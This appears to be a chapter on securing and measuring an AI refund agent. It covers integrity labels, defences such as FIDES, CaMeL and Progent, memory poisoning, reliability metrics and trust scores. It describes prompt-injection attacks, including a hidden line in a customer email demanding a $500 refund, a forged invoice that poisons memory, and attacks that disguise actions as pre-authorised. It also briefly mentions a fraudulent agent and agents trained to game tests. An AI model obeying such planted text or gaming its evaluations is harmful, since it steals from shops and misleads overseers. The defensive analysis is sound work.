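The strict version would make the refund agent useless. Suppose the payment system and the refund rules are at level 3, courier reports are at level 2, and customers' emails are at level 1. An agent that can write to the payment system must be at level 3, so it can't read the emails.

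Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy. A program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

*new level = the lower of (current level, level of the data just read)*

An agent still can't write to anything above its current level. The refund agent starts its session at level 3 and stays there while it reads the refund rules. Reading a courier's report lowers it to level 2, and reading a customer's email lowers it to level 1. After that, it can't write to the payment system, which is above level 1.

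An agent's trust level can fall in the middle of a task because of what it reads, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The safe choice is for the platform to apply the stricter of two grades, the tier it has assigned to the agent and the integrity of what the agent has read in this session. The fall shouldn't count against the agent's record, because opening a customer's email, for example, isn't evidence of incompetence or bad intentions.

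Under the low-water-mark policy, a program's level can fall but can't rise again until the program restarts, so the order of work matters. An agent can pay yesterday's approved refunds and then open today's emails, but if it opens the emails first, its level drops and it can't pay the refunds. Researchers at Stony Brook University use the term self-revocation for this problem, in which a program loses permissions because of its own earlier actions and then fails in ways its developers never planned for. Language-model agents can handle this better than ordinary programs because the platform can tell the agent when it has blocked an action, and the agent can try something else.

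### Planted instructions in a refund email

Many defences against prompt injection try to recognise malicious text, either by training the model to ignore planted instructions or by adding a filter that looks for them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which people typed commands into web forms. Filters didn't solve that problem, but fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's text did, because the database then couldn't interpret the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the same fix isn't available inside a language model.

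Filters and training reduce the number of successful attacks. But Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against each of twelve published defences. Most of these defences had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks, yet most failed over 90% of the time against the new ones. Attackers can also keep trying, since anyone can send the shop a hundred emails. In one set of tests on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred, though newer models may resist better.

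Information-flow control takes Biba's approach and ignores what the text says. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft that works this way. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. **Label:** every piece of data that enters the agent's context (the text the model can see) gets the label "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on its source.
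2. **Spread:** anything the model produces from a context containing untrusted data is also untrusted.
3. **Check:** before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. For example, the policy might allow payments only if everything behind them is trusted.

A second label lists who may read each piece of data. When the agent combines two documents, only people who could read both may read the result. The policy can then stop the agent from emailing one customer's order history to another customer.

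Suppose a customer emails that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, and adds a hidden line saying that the refund limit is now $500 and the agent should pay the full amount. The manager's instructions and the refund rules are trusted, but the agent's context becomes untrusted once it reads the email. If the model follows the hidden line and requests a $500 refund, that request is untrusted too, so the policy check blocks it without relying on the model to notice the attack.

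The policy also blocks the legitimate $40 refund. Nearly every refund starts with a customer's email, so an agent under this policy would rarely pay one.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

The main objection to integrity labels is that they spread until the agent can do nothing useful. FIDES addresses this by keeping most untrusted text out of the agent's context. When a tool returns an untrusted email, such as a customer complaint, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can then forward the complaint to the warehouse by passing the variable to another tool. Because the agent never reads the text, its own context stays trusted.

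Some tasks require the agent to know what the text says. For these, the agent can send the variable to a quarantined reader, a second language model that has no tools, and restrict the form of the answer. The refund could then go as follows:

1. The agent receives the customer's email as a variable. It can see the sender's address, because mail servers can verify that.
2. It asks the quarantined reader whether the customer reports damage on arrival, and allows only "yes" or "no".
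3. It uses the sender's address to find the order in the shop's own records, which give the $40 price and the original card.
4. It requests a $40 refund. The shop's policy accepts an untrusted yes-or-no answer for this purpose, though it would reject untrusted text.

The hidden line can still make the quarantined reader wrongly output "yes". The attacker then gets $40 for an undamaged kettle, but can't get $500, because the amount doesn't come from the email. A customer could get the same $40 by lying about the damage, so the planted instruction is no more useful than an ordinary false claim, which the shop has to deal with anyway.

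The shop has to choose its questions carefully, though. If it lets the reader return free text, or asks "how much should we refund?", the attacker regains control of the amount.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more completely. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), one model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside text. A quarantined model reads the text while the program runs, but can't change the program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against a policy for each tool. Planted text therefore can't add a step, though it can still corrupt a value that a planned step uses. The policies can be more specific than "trusted" and "untrusted", but somebody has to write them correctly for every tool.

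Neither system blocks every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that FIDES ignores implicit flows, which are information that someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent offers a free replacement only to customers marked as valuable in the shop's private notes. A customer who gets the offer can infer that they are marked as valuable, even though the agent never copied the notes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that preventing such leaks would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

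### Security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks with planted attacks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. All three agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
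| No labels or checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy check is what makes FIDES secure. With the check turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the agent could still open a hidden variable and follow what it found there. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successes against the full system. Costa and colleagues reviewed these by hand and concluded that none was a real breach of the policy.)

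Hidden variables and the quarantined reader recovered part of the lost work, averaging about 8 percentage points more than labels and checks alone. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the advantage grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 was better at using variables. Both models are now old, so a current model would probably do better. The tests didn't use restricted answers such as "yes" or "no", which might also have helped.

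A better model can't complete all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. An attacker could have written the file, so FIDES correctly refused under its policy, even though the user wanted the bill paid.

Defenses in other systems also reduce the number of tasks completed. Girrens and Wang's SPA writes its entire plan before using any tool, then checks the labels throughout the plan. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in consequential actions. CaMeL seems to have done better: according to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, while using almost three times as much text. The systems ran on different models,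 so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of these results come from tests against fixed lists of attacks, as did the good scores of the twelve failed defences. In June 2026, they reported testing one defence, Progent, with an attack designed for it. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules instead of tracking labels. It is vulnerable because a language model writes the rules and may update them after reading a tool's results. The attack therefore described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the rules.

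Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2% and remained effective against the tailored attack, which succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But task completion under ordinary attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This is fairly weak evidence for the whole class of defences, because the agent ran on a small open model and faced only one kind of tailored attack. The polite wording meant to fool the rule-writer may also have made the agent less likely to obey. The study did not test attacks on FIDES or CaMeL. Their checks are still harder to manipulate with wording than a filter is, because ordinary code makes the decision, but an attacker can look for harmful actions that the policy allows.

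### Untrusted text in long-term memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and the notes may not record where the information came from. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a forged invoice with an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments. The agent summarises the invoice in its memory. Weeks later, it treats the summary as its own note and pays the attacker. Restarting the agent does not stop this attack, because a restart clears the context but leaves the summary in memory.

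Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which untrusted text can come to look trustworthy:

- **Summaries:** the agent rewrites a customer's claim in its own words, such as "this customer is pre-approved for refunds".
- **Trusted tools:** the shop's own database returns a comment that the customer typed into a form.
- **False agreement:** an attacker sends the same claim from several addresses, so that it appears to have independent support.

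Louck's system records the origin of each memory when the agent saves it, based on how the information arrived rather than on its content. Anything derived from untrusted information stays untrusted, as under the low-water-mark rule, so a summary of a customer's email has no more authority than the email.

In Louck's tests on eight models, a defence that scored memories by their content stopped every direct attack but let through 68% of the disguised ones, the same as with no defence. Louck also tried using a language model as the judge, with different thresholds for blocking. The only threshold that stopped all the disguised attacks also blocked every legitimate action. Louck's own system stopped both kinds of attack without blocking any legitimate action that had proper confirmation. This result assumes that every memory is labelled correctly when it enters the system, which would be harder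 to guarantee in a real shop.

Hu and colleagues propose a similar rule and add a way to withdraw a source later. Each source has a counter, and every note records the counters of the sources behind it. When the owner finds that an invoice is forged, the counter goes up by one. Any summary that recorded the old number is then no longer trusted, even if someone restores it from a backup. With this method, the shop wouldn't have to find every note that a dishonest customer's emails had influenced. Hu and colleagues have published the design but have not yet built it.

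### Raising a label

If labels could only go down, an agent could never act on outside information, however well someone had checked it. Louck allows an upgrade only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the information or when the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and covers a particular amount and recipient, so an attacker can't swap in a different account after the user has agreed. Removing the upgrades from Louck's system didn't let any attacks through, but it cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

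For the cracked kettle, the two sources could be the courier's damage report and a scan from the warehouse that received the returned item. Suppose each wrongly confirms 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 0.25% of false claims. But if the courier and the warehouse worker both just look at the customer's photograph, a good forgery could fool them together, and the rate could be as high as 5%. For this reason, Louck doesn't count repeated messages from untrusted sources as confirmation, but the shop still has to work out whether two trusted sources have separate evidence.

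Many claims will have no second source, so a person has to decide. That brings back approval fatigue, and small refunds may not be worth a person's time. The shop could accept a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined reader for refunds up to $50 and require two confirmations for larger ones.

All these methods depend on the first label being right. If a manager pastes a customer's email into the agent's instructions, the system labels the email as trusted, because it treats everything the manager enters that way. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would stop working whenever a developer forgot a label.

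Labels also don't protect people who read an agent's output. A planted line might make the agent leave an earlier false claim out of its summary for the manager. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless and doesn't check them before delivery. If the manager approves a $400 refund because of the summary, the approval is genuine and the payment goes through.

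## Measuring an agent's reliability

An agent will get some refunds wrong even when nobody has tampered with it or its inputs. People usually measure how often by running the agent once through a set of test tasks and reporting its accuracy, the share it gets right. But two agents with the same accuracy can need very different treatment.

### Two agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose the shop's requests fall into ten equally common types. A steady agent always handles nine types correctly and always mishandles the tenth, orders paid partly with a gift card. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every request, whatever its type. Either agent would lose the shop $18,200 per thousand refunds.

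If staff take over the gift-card orders, the steady agent gets everything else right, and the shop gains $1,800. No such rule helps with the erratic agent, because it could make a mistake on any request. The chance that it handles the same request correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times:

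*outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, the lowest score possible at 90% accuracy.

The steady agent is easy to restrict only if the payment system can recognise a gift-card order before the agent handles it. Majority voting can make the erratic agent more reliable, because it reduces errors that vary randomly from run to run. With five runs per request, the agent's error rate would fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

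### Testing 15 models

In engineering, reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit language-model agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of tasks an agent will meet. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which matter across aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

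Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep more of the traditional definition. They accept a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, the conditions it covers, and evidence from the exact version of the system in use. These requirements are hard to meet for a general assistant, but the refund shop could meet them, since it knows what a wrong refund is and what its customers usually ask for.

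Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles airline customer service for a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

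Each agent attempted every task five times. In further tests, the researchers reworded the instructions to include typos and abbreviations like those of real users, changed details such as date formats, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate model checked whether it had broken any rules.

The table compares four of the models on τ-bench, using Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the equivalent results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models. Higher is better in every row.

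| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Same result on repeated runs (outcome consistency) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording (prompt robustness) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Confidence matches accuracy (calibration) | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
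| Confidence separates right from wrong (discrimination) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Runs that broke no rule | 36% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With only 26 tasks, small differences between models mean little. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs per task rather than five. If so, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in one more run than GPT-5.2.

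### Consistency

Outcome consistency has risen much less than accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* reports consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA, with the least accurate model tied for the highest score. That model answers 12.9% of questions correctly, so it is consistent mainly because it keeps failing. Platform operators should therefore always consider consistency together with accuracy.

Using only a few runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. The agent with a 90% chance of success gets all five runs right on 59% of tasks, and each of those tasks gets a consistency score of 1, the maximum. Its measured consistency would average about 0.71, although its true value is 0.64.

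Two other measures cover how the agent works. Trajectory consistency compares the actions in different runs of the same task, first by how often each kind of action occurs and then by their order. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research team's public dashboard, gives the models 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions but only 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. For example, a refund agent might read the refund rules and pay the customer in every run, but sometimes pay before reading the rules. Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of steps vary between runs.

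Overall consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores. Smaller models often score as high as larger ones or higher, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful, for instance in a brainstorming tool. A shop that has to explain its refunds to an auditor would probably prefer an agent that follows the same steps every time.

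### Robustness

Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

*robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1*

Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for rewording on τ-bench means only that it stayed at least as accurate as before, which was 20.5%.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, especially on GAIA, where they ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy there, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical faults well but do worse when instructions are reworded.

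The evidence about technical faults is weaker than it looks, because the agents probably saw few of them. The researchers set 20% of tool calls to fail, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. The agents would then have seen errors on about 2% of calls.

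The difference between GAIA and τ-bench is encouraging for the shop, because a refund agent with a handful of tools is more like the agents in τ-bench. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may start a completely different web search and build on the mistake. τ-bench gives the agent a small set of tools, so fewer things can go wrong after a misreading, and most recent models lost little accuracy there.

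### Predictability

An agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can pass those cases to a person. Two measures test this ability, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. Princeton's *Methodology* describes sorting the tasks into ten groups by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

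*calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (group's share of tasks × gap between confidence and accuracy)*

Suppose the refund agent is 95% confident about 80 refunds and gets 72 of them (90%) right. It is 60% confident about another 20 and gets 10 (50%) right. The weighted gaps are 0.8 × 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.10, which add up to 0.06, so the agent's calibration is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5. An agent that gets 82% of refunds right and always reports 82% confidence has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is only 0.5, so its ratings don't help a clerk choose which refunds to check.

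Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination hasn't improved reliably. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.57 for discrimination on GAIA, down from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scores 0.52 on τ-bench, so a shop that used the model's confidence to choose which refunds to review would do little better than choosing at random. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 on τ-bench is more useful, but a clerk who checked only its least confident refunds would still miss many errors.

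Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with the Brier score, which combines both qualities. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. This score depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76. If it becomes right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, it scores 0.91, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

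### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean that an agent's failures do limited harm. Their score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

*safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule × average severity in those runs)*

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst counts. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

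Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs, with an average severity of 0.7. Violations have therefore become much rarer since 2024, but they are not much milder. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is what the shop is worried about.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on the other three dimensions, behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Its safety score is 0.99, so including it would raise the agent's average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

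### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Averaged over both sets of tasks, the least accurate model on the dashboard has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability have produced only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

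The two scales aren't directly comparable, since even a very weak agent scores fairly high on reliability. Between those two models, accuracy covered about three quarters of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability about half. Reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to in the raw scores.

The researchers have since corrected some of their early results. Four readers spotted that the first formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave zero to any task with mixed results. The range of 30% to 75% in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced the first version, is therefore out of date. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a task file or from online copies of the test, and closed these loopholes.

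The main finding still holds after the corrections and with newer models. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The dashboard doesn't yet cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on identical tasks, including on repeated runs. Toloka is a data vendor that used its own tests and collected the two models' results at different times, so this is only weak evidence that a newer model can be less reliable.

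Measuring reliability is useful while agents are imperfect, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks.

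The objection is stronger for consistency than for the other dimensions. An agent with 99% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, so measuring consistency separately adds little. But the same agent might do much worse when customers phrase their requests differently, and its accuracy doesn't show whether its remaining errors cost $5 or $5,000. The refund agent still loses a little money at 99% accuracy, so these differences could decide whether it is worth using.

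### Reliable agents with the wrong aim

Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. The fraudulent agent B could do well on every measure except safety, and it might do well on safety too if the test cases included none of its accomplices' claims. Reliability tests show only what an agent does under the tested conditions, so a platform needs separate evidence about the agent's intentions.

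The experiment also left out deliberate attacks. An agent that handles a customer's typos perfectly might still follow a hidden instruction in the same email. Developers who know that platforms look at these scores may also train agents to do well on the tests without fixing the underlying failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat good scores as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

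### Rare, very costly failures

The designers kept the safety score out of the average because of a weakness that the score itself shares. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 5% of runs scores 0.9875, and so does one that commits high-severity violations in 1.25% of runs. The scale also treats a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. The shop might rate a wrong $20 refund as low severity and a wrong $20,000 catering refund as high, although the second costs a thousand times as much.

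When a few failures cost far more than the rest, a test can easily miss most of the expected loss. Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes only on catering orders, which are one in every thousand requests, and wrongly refunds $20,000 on 10% of them. That is one wrong refund per 10,000 requests, or an average loss of $2 per request, which cancels the shop's entire saving. But a test on 1,000 ordinary requests would include no wrong refunds about 90% of the time, and the agent would appear perfect.

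Running more ordinary tests is an inefficient way to solve this problem. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate too low to confirm with test flights. Pan and colleagues recommend borrowing two methods from reliability engineering. One is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, what would cause each failure, and how they would detect and limit it. The other is accelerated testing, which exposes the system to difficult conditions much more often than normal use would.

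If the shop's list includes catering orders, the shop can test the agent on 50 of them. An agent that mishandles 10% would make at least one mistake in 99.5% of such tests. The shop can then multiply the failure rate by how common catering orders are to estimate the loss in normal use. This only works for failures someone has thought of, so Pan and colleagues also recommend monitoring the agent after deployment. They warn that incident counts give a failure rate only if someone also records how much work the agent did. Three bad refunds in a month would be alarming among 100 requests, but much less so among 100,000.

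If a shop caps its agent's refunds at $50, the agent can't issue a larger one, so the shop would do better to focus its testing on rare failures that a spending limit can't prevent, such as sending one customer's order history to another.

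## Turning a track record into a trust level

The refund agent adds to its track record at the shop with every refund it handles. Many platforms condense this record into a trust score, which they use to set the agent's trust level.

### Estimating reliability from a record

An agent that has handled one refund correctly has a success rate of 100%, which is obviously too generous. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this with a standard result from statistics. Before the agent's first refund, the shop treats every reliability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An agent with reliability *p* produces a given sequence of *r* successes and *s* failures with probability *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. After seeing the record, the shop weights each possible *p* by this amount. The result is a beta distribution, and its average is:

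*expected reliability = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)*

In effect, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8.

The average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 20 successes and no failures scores 21/22, and one with 200 successes and 10 failures scores 201/212. Both are about 0.95. But there is an 11% chance that the first agent's true reliability is below 90%, compared with about 0.4% for the second.

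A 95% lower bound, the value that the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability, takes this into account. It is about 87% for the first agent and 92% for the second. If a task requires 90% reliability, the second agent is the safer choice today, even with its ten known mistakes, although the first may turn out to be better.

### Forgetting old evidence

The beta estimate assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Jøsang and Ismail allow for change by shrinking the old totals before adding each new result:

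*new total = λ × old total + latest result*

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0.99, a refund counts half as much after the agent has handled 69 more. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds correctly, then a faulty update makes it get half of them wrong. After 50 more refunds, its score is about 0.98 without forgetting and about 0.80 with λ at 0.99.

Forgetting also limits how confident the shop can be. With λ at 0.99, the totals never exceed 100 refunds' worth of evidence, however long the agent works. A higher λ allows more confidence but makes the score slower to react. The right value depends on how quickly the agent might change, which the shop can only guess.

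### When an agent may act alone

Suppose a correct action gains *g* and a wrong one loses *L*. Letting the agent act alone pays, on average, if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means:

*p > L ÷ (L + g)*

For the refund agent, the threshold is 200/202, or about 99%. The average estimate passes it after 100 clean refunds, when it reaches 101/102. A shop that cared only about its average profit could let the agent act alone at that point. But there is still a 37% chance that the agent's true reliability is below the threshold, in which case the shop would lose money in the long run by letting it act alone.

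The 95% lower bound passes the threshold after about 300 clean refunds. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use nearly the same calculation to criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They admit that their own company's product still uses ten by default.

The product also resets the count to zero whenever a person rejects an action. Under that rule, an agent that gets 99.5% of refunds right would need about 710 reviewed refunds, on average, to get 302 right in a row. The beta estimate still counts the successes from before a failure. With one failure in the record, its lower bound passes the threshold at about 475 refunds in total, no matter when the failure occurred.

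Taneja and Weber point out that an agent's clean record under review depends partly on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose a clerk catches only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the same catch rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, and the shop counts every approval as a success. An agent that gets 98% of refunds right, and so loses money, would have a 44% chance of earning 302 approvals in a row. If the clerk caught every mistake, the chance would be 0.2%. The shop could reduce this problem by counting a refund as a success only after someone has checked the returned item.

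These calculations also assume that refunds are independent. If 300 customers all returned the same faulty kettle, the shop would learn little about how the agent handles anything else.

### Slow gains and fast losses

The beta estimate gives a success and a failure equal weight. *AGENTCAP* uses a trust score that rises slowly and falls quickly. With its default settings, the rules are:

*after a normal outcome: new trust = trust + 0.01 × (1 − trust)*

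*after an anomaly: new trust = trust × 0.7*

An anomaly is a request that the system's policy denies, or a completed action that the surrounding software flags. An agent starts at 0.8, and three anomalies in a row lower its trust to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27.

Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the agent's score and 1. After three anomalies, the gap is 0.726, and it has to shrink to 0.2 for the score to return to 0.8. That takes about 130 normal outcomes, since 0.726 × 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.2. In practice, the third anomaly puts the agent in a sandbox with no permissions, so someone would have to release it before its score could start to recover.

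*AGENTCAP*'s example policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A new agent loses this permission after one anomaly and needs 79 normal outcomes to regain it. A long record offers little protection, because even an agent with a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.7 after one anomaly. An agent with anomalies in 1% of its actions would average about 0.77, just below the threshold.

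This strictness suits payments, but the score depends on what the system counts as an anomaly. A wrong refund that nobody flags counts as a normal outcome, so the fraudulent agent B's score would rise with each unflagged theft. An honest agent also loses trust when it follows a planted instruction and the policy refuses the resulting request. A hostile customer could send three emails containing such instructions to try to get the shop's agent sandboxed. If that worked, the money would be safe, but the agent would stop handling refunds for everyone.

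*AGENTCAP* as a whole cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%. On InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks, it fell from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o.

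Most of this protection may come from checks other than the trust score. The system also checks the stated purpose of each call and rejects payment recipients that come only from untrusted text, and the tests did not separate these effects. A smaller test varied the trust settings across 23 configurations. Agents reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and every configuration allowed the one legitimate request it was tested on. Operators can evidently tune the rule, but the test does not show which settings are best. None of the tests involved attackers who adapted to the system.

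### A minimum for each component

With a single score, an agent's strengths can hide a serious weakness. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, keep separate scores for five "layers" of trust: factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to a role, social accountability and institutional governance. Each score resembles a beta estimate with forgetting, but failures carry extra weight. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of the checks in one layer and each failure counts *ω* times, its score settles around:

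*long-run score = ρ ÷ (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))*

If failures count triple, an agent that passes 90% of checks scores 0.75. This score no longer estimates the chance of success, so a platform can't compare it directly with the expected-loss threshold. The refund agent's 99% threshold would become about 0.97 on this scale.

The system then combines the scores in three steps:

1. It lowers the score of any layer that depends on a weaker one. For example, an agent that gets its facts wrong also loses trust in its behaviour.
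2. It combines the layers into an average that leans heavily towards the lowest scores. Layers that have recently caused more harm get more weight.
3. It grants a permission only if this average passes a threshold and each layer that the permission requires passes its own minimum.

A shop could apply the same idea to simpler components. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.99 for calculating amounts, 0.99 for following the refund rules and 0.60 for matching customers to orders. The plain average is 0.86, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. With equal weights, the kind of average that Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation gives 0.71, which would fail. A separate minimum of 0.9 for matching customers would block payments even if the other two scores were perfect.

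Nipu and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. A simulated agent was about 90% reliable in every layer for 80 steps. Its factual reliability then fell to 30%, but it stayed as agreeable as before. The system withdrew the high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after this drop, over 400 runs. A system based only on behaviour would never have withdrawn it. They had already proved the limits on the combined score, and a check with 20,000 random inputs found no violations.

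The fast response may partly reflect a low starting point. Because failures count triple, each layer's score would have settled near 0.75 before any reductions for weaker layers. The combined score was therefore probably not far above the 0.55 needed to keep the permission. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents would lose access by mistake. They also assume that some check can detect the hidden weakness, and that assumption might not hold for agent B.

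### Promotion and demotion in practice

Utah is testing earned autonomy for prescription renewals. An AI system from Doctronic handles the renewals under an agreement that waives some state rules. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes three phases. First, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the system proves consistently safe, clinicians then review each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the last phase, they check only a random sample. The pilot was still in its first phase in April 2026.

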